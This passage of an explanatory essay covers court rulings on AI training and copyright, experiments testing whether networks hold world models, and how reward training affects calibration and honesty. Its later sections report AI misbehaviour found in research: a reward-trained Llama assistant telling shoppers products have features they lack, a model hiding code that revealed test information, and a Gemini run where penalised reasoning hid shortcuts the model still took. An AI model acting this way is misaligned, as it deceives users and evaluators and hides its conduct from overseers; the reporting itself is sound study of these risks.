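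Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the weights. British law prohibits importing or distributing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this test because training them had involved copying its photographs onto servers, which would have been unlawful in the United Kingdom. It did not claim that the weights contained any of the photographs. Stability answered that an article must be a physical object and that a copy must contain the work at some point.

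The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected Stability's first argument, holding that an article may be intangible. She accepted its second, and the law blog TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes her ruling that a model "which does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works" is not an infringing copy. In one of the precedents before her, a memory chip had been an infringing copy for a fraction of a second because it contained a copy of a computer game's data for that time. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights never contained a photograph. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that she also decided, in Getty's favor, that its pictures had been used in training and that offering the weights for download in the United Kingdom amounted to importing them.

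The judge relied on unchallenged expert evidence that one training data set took up around 220 terabytes, while the weights of early versions of Stable Diffusion fit into 3.44 gigabytes. The weights are about 64,000 times smaller, so they can't contain all the pictures, but they could contain some. One 64,000th of a data set with over five billion pictures is tens of thousands of pictures, and more if the network stores them in less detail.

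The experts in the Getty case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of training images. In their agreed technical summary, they explained that a network may use most of its weights for general patterns and some for individual pictures. Each picture has only a small effect on the weights and competes with the others, so memorization usually results from duplication, especially of pictures that share little with the rest. But the High Court of Justice had no evidence that the model had memorized any of Getty's works, and Getty did not allege that it had.

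### Comparing the rulings

The two courts reached opposite results partly because they considered different facts. In Munich, GEMA produced outputs that matched particular lyrics. In London, Getty conceded that the model contained no copies and argued that its claim didn't require any. One can therefore accept both that GPT-4 had stored nine lyrics and that nobody had shown that Stable Diffusion had stored a Getty photograph. Neither finding is strong evidence about the rest of the training data. The European Audiovisual Observatory points out that the Munich decision relates only to the nine lyrics.

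The courts' reasoning also differs. The London judge, as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. OpenAI described its own models in much the same way, but the Munich judges considered the description irrelevant. They were right that it doesn't rule out storage, because the exact wording of a song that appears on hundreds of web pages is also a pattern in the training data. If Getty had presented a near-copy of one of its photographs generated by the model, the London judge would have had to decide whether weights that can reproduce a work also store it, and her description would not have answered that question.

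Neither ruling is final. *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that Getty was about to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable after all. GEMA's case against OpenAI was still under appeal at the Higher Regional Court in Munich at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de.

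The same article reports that on 31 July the Munich Regional Court also decided largely for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music. That case concerned six songs, again including "Atemlos", and the decision can be appealed. The order in LG München I (2026) first prohibits copying the songs in the United States to train a model. A developer can delete such copies afterwards, so the ban doesn't depend on whether anything remains in the weights.

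## Experiments that test for a model of the world

A structure inside a network, such as a street plan or a law of motion, counts as a world model if it matches how some part of the world is arranged or behaves and the network uses it. A network whose weights hold the lyrics of "Atemlos" may or may not also contain a world model. Researchers mostly look for world models in small networks that they train on board games, street grids or simulated orbits, because they know the facts behind that data.

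### Probes, interventions and consistency tests

A probe estimates a fact, such as which squares of a game board hold a disc, from a network's internal activity. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record its activity and train the probe on cases where they know the answer. If the probe is right about new inputs, the activity carries information about the fact. But the network may not use that information, and the input may already have revealed the fact.

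Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, which is the score a program reaches from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score the whole input allows. He then asks how much of the gap between them the probe closes:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Earlier researchers had used probes to estimate where places are from the activity that their names produced in Meta's Llama 2. On a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate, the probe for the largest version scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.36 for places in New York City. A program that used only the letter combinations in the names scored 0.61 and 0.33. The worldwide probe closed 77% of the gap between that program's score and a perfect score, while the New York probe closed about 4%, which is within the margin of error. Llama 2 may still contain a map of New York,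 but this probe can't show it. Another probe had identified users' ages from the activity of a Llama 2 chatbot with 98% accuracy, but a program that used only the wording of the conversations did equally well.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Researchers change the network's activity so that it encodes a different fact, then check whether the output changes to match. If it does, the network uses the facts they altered in the situations they tried, but anything else it encodes may still be inaccurate.

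Consistency tests check whether a network's outputs, taken together, fit a single world, without examining the network's internals. They can expose contradictions that no single answer reveals. But a failure doesn't show whether the network's world model is wrong or whether the network has a good one and uses it badly.

### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. To work out who holds each square from a list of moves, one therefore has to follow all the changes of colour.

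Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on the move lists of 20 million Othello games, generated by choosing legal moves at random. They gave the model neither the rules nor a picture of the board, so it had to learn even which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out recall of whole games, they trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had never encountered was 0.02%.

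Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified about a quarter. To intervene, they adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They had to repeat this in each later layer, because those layers otherwise partly restored the original board. In 1,000 test positions, the network's predictions then had an average of 0.12 errors when checked against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well for 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce. Since the network can't have encountered those boards in training, this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from an internal record of the board.

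These probes were themselves small neural networks. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, had failed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Using this encoding, they could alter the internal board with simple vector arithmetic.

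Garg later compared the result with a demanding baseline, a program that tracked which player had placed a disc on each square but ignored all changes of colour. It still got about 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, so it gave no evidence of a world model. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the network's activity also encodes the changes of colour. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also found the board layout in seven different language models that they trained on the game.

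A network with an accurate internal board can still produce illegal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the original network gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% near the end. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which covers only the top prediction. Anyone who samples from the network, as chatbot providers usually do with their models, will occasionally get an illegal move. Linear probes could also detect from the network's activity whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke.

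### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model when most moves are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of anything, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

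They therefore designed two tests that use longer sequences. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test uses routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the network allows the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and wrote routes between them as lists of compass directions. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained one network on shortest routes and another on random walks through the city. The shortest-route network found a shortest route for 97% of new trips. To simulate detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach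 the destination.

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Compression score (perfect = 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score, recall (perfect = 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
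| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

They also drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route would not fit otherwise. The map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's own error rate, it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

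The same tests distinguished two Othello networks that had both passed earlier tests. The network trained on random games did well, but the one trained on tournament games failed when the researchers replaced some of its moves. Large language models also did poorly. GPT-4, then one of the best, solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues fixed the answer. But its compression score was 0.21, because when two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often allowed different further clues after each.

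### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity of the random-walk network and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its map. At 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the activity at least nine times out of ten. Probes also correctly predicted which intersection a turn leads to for 89% of legal turns at intersections left out of the probes' training.

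They then tested whether the network uses this map. They chose scenes in which the taxi was one turn from its destination, and replaced the activity that encodes its position with the activity for another intersection, also one turn from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 scenes, the network chose the turn that would have been correct from the substituted position. Without the substitution, it never chose that turn. A separate part of the activity encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this part, the network's turns stayed legal, but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

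According to Beckmann and colleagues, the strange streets appear because the network sometimes represents the taxi at the wrong intersection. Its codes for more than 4,500 intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the code for a wrong intersection can become active. The network may then output a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happens mainly when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions make up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in a rerun of the map test. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the share of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

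This is good evidence that many of the errors come from misplacing the taxi rather than from a wrong map. It may also explain why the comparison with random errors was misleading, since random errors fall anywhere, while the network's errors cluster in long, unusual trips and often fit some other part of the city. But a compression score of 0.69 is still well short of 1, and an illegal instruction is useless to a driver even if the network's map is good.

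The reply doesn't show that the shortest-route network had a good map, because the network's activity reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections. In the 2024 study, a probe had found the right intersection in 91% of examples from that network. Both figures can be right, because an average over examples counts busy intersections more often, and many others may fall just short of the 90% mark. Even so, the shortest-route network, which found the shortest route 97% of the time, had a much poorer map than the network that learned from random routes. It did encode the direction of the destination, which may be enough for ordinary trips when combined with a patchy map.

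The random-walk network's larger size doesn't explain the difference. An equally large network trained on slightly varied shortest routes did barely better than the small one, at 17.1%, while a much smaller network trained on random walks matched the large one. Random walks also supplied more training text, but they include streets and turns that no sensible route does, and a network can't learn those from sensible routes alone.

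The training objective also matters. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks trained on random walks, one of which also learned to predict its own next internal state. Probes recovered 95% of the street connections from that network and 82% from the other. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that networks trained on the shortest routes handled occasional detours better when they learned to predict several tokens at once.

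### Orbits and the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that predicts orbits may have learned something like Kepler's ellipses or something like Newton's law, which also applies to problems the ellipses don't cover.

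Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The network predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with a score above 0.9999 out of 1. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it further on a small sample of true forces. A network that already uses the law should need only a few examples to learn to output forces, since they follow directly from the masses and distances, but this network's predictions for the remaining points were poor.

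Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on forces from 10,000 solar systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's answers. They repeated the search on five sets of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that work for predicting positions but not forces.

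The test may explain part of the failure. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the mass is hard to infer from a list of positions. Still, a network that applied Newton's law with the wrong mass would produce forces that fall with the square of the distance, and the force doesn't fall that way in any of the five formulas.

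In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the set-up of the 2025 experiment, which had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals were therefore as unrelated as two random words. Even after training, the network represented a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud, which is a poor basis for calculating distances.

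They made three changes, using simplified orbits around a sun of fixed mass. First, they gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it did not have to learn which positions are close together. Small errors then accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off, so they added random noise to the positions during training, and the network learned to correct for it. These two changes gave accurate predictions but not Newton's law. The third change was to limit how many earlier positions the network could use. When it could use 100, probes found the dimensions of the ellipse in its activity almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998, but found the force less precisely, at about 0.9. When it could use only the last two, probes found the force more precisely than the ellipse, with a score of 0.999 for the force.

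The reason lies in how motion works. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a(t)

where a(t) is the acceleration that gravity causes. The first two terms simply continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network that receives only two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, because nothing else is missing. Newton's law appeared because the researchers had removed the alternative.

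The networks that fitted ellipses to longer histories also made smaller errors, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. If accurate prediction is the only objective, training does not favor the force law. An ellipse correctly describes an orbit, so these networks had a world model too, but it would not work for a spacecraft that fires its engines. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the force law would handle such unfamiliar cases. Their evidence for both kinds of network comes from linear probes, which show that a network's activity encodes the force but do not test whether the network would apply it to a new task, as the 2025 experiment did.

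### Physical laws in generated video

A video model that shows a ball rolling convincingly may have learned how balls move, or it may imitate the most similar clip in its training data. An experimenter who controls the training data can test which. Suppose the training clips show only very slow and very fast balls, and the model must continue a clip of a ball at medium speed. If it has learned the law of motion, the ball should keep its speed. If it imitates the nearest clip, the ball should speed up or slow down. Widely used large video models have trained on so many clips that outsiders can't tell which one is nearest, so most studies test only whether the generated videos obey physical laws.

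People can judge whether generated videos follow the laws of physics. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 prompts, each with the physically correct outcome, and had 459 people rate the videos that eight models produced from them. Each model receives a separate score for each of 13 laws of mechanics, fluids and optics, because a single score would hide the difference between a model that gets reflections wrong and one that gets collisions wrong. When the ratings were split randomly in half, both halves gave nearly the same ranking of the models, so the judgments are consistent. Raters may still miss errors too small to see, such as a ball that falls slightly too slowly.

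*Apple-π* (July 2026), a benchmark, found that video models generally do better when a scene involves one law than when it involves several in succession. If a ball falls and then hits another, its speed at impact determines the outcome of the collision, and the models often fail to carry such quantities from one stage to the next. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the same laws apply to both.

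Imitation would explain these results, since chains of events vary more than single events and a close match in the training data is harder to find. But *Apple-π* attributes the drop in real scenes mainly to difficulty identifying and tracking objects in realistic images. A model could then have the right law and apply it to the wrong position, much as the random-walk network chose turns for the wrong intersection. Scores for finished videos can't distinguish between these explanations.

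*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (November 2026) tested more directly whether models trained only to predict pixels, with no extra penalty for breaking physical laws, learn the laws or only what motion looks like. The models reproduced the laws "to varying degrees". This rules out the blanket claims that video models simulate physics and that they learn only appearances. It also fits an earlier finding by Motamed and colleagues that even models whose videos look very realistic violate basic physical principles (cited in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, 2026).

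### World models that cover part of a world

A network that learns to predict moves may record only as much of the board as it needs for that, and the 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in Othello. They took networks that could already predict moves and trained them to output the whole board instead. Their boards were often wrong, but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. When trained on other new tasks, the networks also tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

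This conflicts less than it seems to with probes that get 99% of squares right, because such a probe would get all 64 squares right only about half the time if its errors were independent. A probe also tests for any trace of the board in the network's activity, while further training shows which information the network most readily applies to a new task.

A network can also group situations by their legal moves and still have a detailed map. In the random-walk taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes, but the network's activity still distinguishes almost all of them. Beckmann and colleagues found that this similarity limits the damage when the network confuses two intersections, because a turn that is legal at one is usually legal at the other.

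A network may also combine a world model with rules of thumb. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) hold that a world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour. They give the example of the Othello network, which has a real internal board but also relies on shortcuts that break down easily.

An agent's success at a task can even come from parts other than its world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied AI agents that learn to forecast the effects of their actions in simple simulations, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Some agents that learned from images earned high rewards although their forecasts went wrong within a few steps. For one type of agent, the researchers removed the parts that had learned to estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the forecasts alone. Performance collapsed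 where the forecasts were poor, because the removed parts had been compensating for them. The errors in the forecasts therefore could not be detected from the rewards.

At least the Othello and random-walk taxi networks therefore contain more than statistics about sequences, since changing their internal board or position changes the output accordingly. The evidence for a faithful and complete map is much narrower, and comes mainly from networks trained on millions of random games or walks, which cover their small worlds far more evenly than human writing covers the real one. Most of the other networks had a partial model, such as a sense of direction with an incomplete map, the shape of an orbit without the force, or some physical laws but not others.

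Today's much larger models may contain more than these small networks do, but the networks show why good answers to familiar questions are weak evidence of good answers to unfamiliar ones. The shortest-route network would almost always have given a driver excellent directions across an open bridge. If the bridge was closed and she had to turn off, its next directions might have included a street that doesn't exist.

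## Experiments on models before and after training for a purpose

The Othello and taxi networks learned only to predict sequences. Most chatbots also go through post-training, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Researchers can compare models before and after this stage to find out how it affects how accurately outputs describe the world and how closely they match the training data.

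### What a reward does to the probabilities

A model trained only to raise its reward would do best by producing the highest-scoring text every time. To prevent this, developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the base model. Let p₀(x) be the base model's probability for an output x, p(x) the new model's probability and r(x) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

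J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p₀(x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so when β is small, the reward has the most influence.

The best distribution multiplies each base probability by a factor that depends on the reward:

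p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of all the products, makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other distribution does better, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log [p*(x) / p₀(x)] + β log Z. If we put this into J, the terms with p₀ cancel and leave

J(p) = β log Z − β Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p*(x)]

The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum is another KL divergence, so it is never negative and equals zero only when p is p*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result the same way.

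The base model gives "open" a probability of 70% because 70% of the bridge notices say "open". If raters give "open" a reward of 1 and "closed" a reward of 0, and β is 0.5, the factor for "open" is exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and the factor for "closed" is 1. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 5.17 and 0.3, so the new probability of "open" is 5.17/5.47, or 94.5%. A model with this probability scores 0.85 on J, and the base model scores 0.70. A model that always outputs "open" scores 0.82, less than the 94.5% model, because its larger penalty outweighs its extra reward.

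*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities using evidence. The base model supplies the prior probabilities, and the factor exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each output. In the example, odds of 7 to 3 for "open" become about 17 to 1.

But nobody has looked at the bridge. The "evidence" is only the assumption that the output is good by the reward's standard. Korbak and colleagues consider a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, training then produces the base model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the texts being inoffensive. If the reward were the log probability that a sentence is true, training would condition on truth instead. Whether the update adds information about the world therefore depends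 on where the reward comes from.

### A better answer and a worse record

If the raters instead check the bridge, find it closed and give the reward of 1 to "closed", the same formula raises that answer's probability from 30% to 76%. The table uses code length to compare how well the three models predict the original notices and today's true answer.

| | Base model | "Open" rewarded | True answer rewarded |
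|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "open" | 70% | 94.5% | 24% |
| Probability of "closed" | 30% | 5.5% | 76% |
| Average code length of the notices | 0.88 bits | 1.31 bits | 1.56 bits |
| Code length of the true answer, "closed" | 1.74 bits | 4.19 bits | 0.40 bits |

Rewarding the true answer makes the model much more accurate about whether the bridge is open today, but much worse as a record of the notices. Encoding the notices with the model now takes 1.56 bits each, while a code that uses no model takes one bit each. If the bridge had been open, training for truth would have produced the results in the middle column, and the record would have worsened by less.

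Someone who knew the reward and β could still recover the 70% from the notices by dividing each probability by its factor. Outputs that earn equal rewards keep their original proportions, so if "the bridge is open" and "yes, it's open" earn the same reward, their relative frequency still reflects the training text. But users rarely know the reward, and they usually see one output rather than a distribution.

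Real training follows the formula only roughly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often give similar results to stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account doesn't explain some regularities, such as average reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

The formula also leaves out post-training on example answers. In an informal update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributed most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models to pre-training and training on example answers, rather than to later stages that use rewards. The team was surprised by this finding and warned against assuming it holds for other model families.

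### Fewer different answers

If a developer leaves out the penalty, the model that maximises the reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite studies from 2018 to 2021 that found less varied and less fluent text after reward training in translation, summarisation, storytelling, dialogue and programming. Those models were far smaller than today's. The penalty counteracts the collapse, but some variety can still be lost, as the bridge example shows.

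Suppose a user asks a model the same question ten times. The base model answers "open" all ten times in only about 3% of such trials, so the user will usually notice that the answers conflict. The model rewarded for "open" gives ten matching answers in about 57% of trials. The user may take this agreement as confirmation, although the underlying notices are as divided as before.

Lost variety isn't always a defect. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a summary of a report may care only about getting one good summary. But they argue that a full distribution lets people measure how uncertain a model is, which matters when mistakes have serious consequences.

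### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's performance on four-option multiple-choice questions before and after reward training. GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, but no longer did after the reward training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reprint the comparison in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

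Kalai and colleagues explain why pre-training tends to produce calibration. If a model systematically gives too much probability to the responses it favours, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower its prediction error, so training that can make such an adjustment should already have made it. This argument concerns calibration to the training text. If 70% of the notices say "open", a base model that gives "open" 70% is perfectly calibrated to them, even if the bridge is open on seven days out of eight. GPT-4's early calibration to correct answers therefore also depended on training text that was mostly right about exam questions.

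Even a reward for correct answers can damage calibration. Suppose the bridge is open on 70% of days and nothing in the prompt indicates what kind of day it is. Each day a checker looks at the bridge and gives a reward of 1 for the right answer, so the average reward is 0.7 for "open" and 0.3 for "closed". With β = 0.5, the formula raises the probability of "open" from 70% to 84%, although the bridge is still open on only 70% of days. Every reward was accurate, but favouring the likelier answer brings a higher average reward than reproducing the odds.

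Chatbot users don't see these probabilities, so they have to rely on the chatbot's wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well hedging signals a wrong answer. Language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, hedging scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones.

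Some of the questions didn't specify their subject, such as "Is the bridge open?" when the user hasn't said which bridge. The models either asked for clarification or answered, and only 27 of their 471 answers to these questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Of the 471 answers, 52.0% were wrong. This is recent evidence that confident wording is a poor guide to accuracy, but the study didn't compare models before and after post-training, so it can't show that post-training caused the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, suggests that post-training could cause it because human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and a network trained on their ratings learns to favor them.

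### Grading that pays for guesses

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Part of the explanation lies in pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on a base model's errors for such facts:

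error rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once matters because it is a good estimate of how many others the text leaves out. The formula includes miscalibration because a model can avoid these errors by outputting "I don't know" more often than its training text does. Doing so makes the model more truthful but, again, a worse record of the data.

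Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way. The tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting ignorance.

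They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability c of being right, the expected score is then

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs one point, so a model that is 70% sure gains 0.4 points on average by answering. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points and the same answer loses 2 points on average. The user's aim determines which threshold is sensible.

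OpenAI's shorter article, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of them, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would misleadingly rank the older model first. The comparison doesn't show how much guessing such grading has caused, because the two models differ in other ways too.

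Kalai and colleagues also note that post-training reduces some errors that base models copy from their training text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Telling shoppers what they want to hear

*Machine Bullshit* tested the effect of rewarding a model for a customer's immediate satisfaction. In its simulated shop, an assistant helps a user who wants a product with a particular feature, such as 5G. The user can see only the prices. The assistant's information about the cheapest product lists the feature as present, lists it as absent or omits it. The researchers ran 3,600 such scenarios on small versions of Meta's Llama models, before and after training on human feedback, and used another language model to classify the replies. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

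| What the assistant's information says | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before the training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to say a product had the feature when it did as when it didn't. Afterwards it was only 1.4 times as likely, so customers could learn very little from its claim.

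The study also asks whether the model had lost the information or had merely stopped reporting it. Its measure of indifference to truth is

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

where "belief" is the probability the model gives to a statement when the same question comes in multiple-choice form. The measure is close to 0 if claims follow these probabilities and close to 1 if they are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score close to 0, because its claims would reliably be the opposite of its beliefs, which preserves Frankfurt's distinction between liars and bullshitters. The training changed the model's claims much more than its multiple-choice answers. Its weights therefore still held much of the information that its sales talk ignored, although a multiple-choice answer is itself an output and not a direct reading of the network's internal state.

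This is strong evidence that a reward can make a model's outputs differ from what it could have reported accurately. It is weaker evidence about chatbots in general, since the experiment used small models and a narrow reward. A customer who rated the assistant after unpacking the product would presumably have given false claims a lower score.

Ratings are also an imprecise measure of what a developer wants. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which pairs of raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. In another, raters agreed with the researchers who hired them 63% of the time.

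### Rewards from checked answers

When a program can check the answer, developers can train a model without ratings. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions reward training on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. If the check works, the training objective no longer conflicts with describing the target correctly.

If a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and a correct solution earns a reward of 1, training with β = 0.5 raises the success rate to only about 7%, while β = 0.1 raises it to 99.6%. A model trained this way can solve problems very reliably even though its outputs are a very poor guide to the answers people usually write down.

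Kalai and colleagues give a small example of what training with rewards for checked answers can achieve. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which the company developed from the same base model using such rewards, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Some of the most impressive correct outputs from models, including the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, are in mathematics, where checks are most dependable. Outsiders can't tell how much of that success is due to checked rewards.

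*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Human inspectors and language-model judges can overlook it, so Efroni plants shortcuts in programming tasks and uses software to detect whether a model takes them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The problem may be shrinking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less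 likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text appears to describe how the model reached its answer, so its target is the model's own processing. Developers read it to find out, for example, whether a program the model wrote passes its tests because it works or because the model took a shortcut.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share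 of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run in which Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not lead to a production model, but it illustrates the general risk that rewarding or penalising a description will change the description without changing what it describes. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

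### Having a purpose and having a goal

An output can be shaped by a purpose even if nothing in the model pursues it, just as a road sign has a purpose but no goals. Korbak and colleagues observe that filtering a base model's outputs can have the same effect as training. In the bridge example, a program could let through every "open" answer and discard about 86% of the "closed" answers at random. Users would then see "open" 94.5% of the time, the same as after the reward training, although the model hadn't changed. The shopping experiment doesn't show that Llama wanted to please its customers either.

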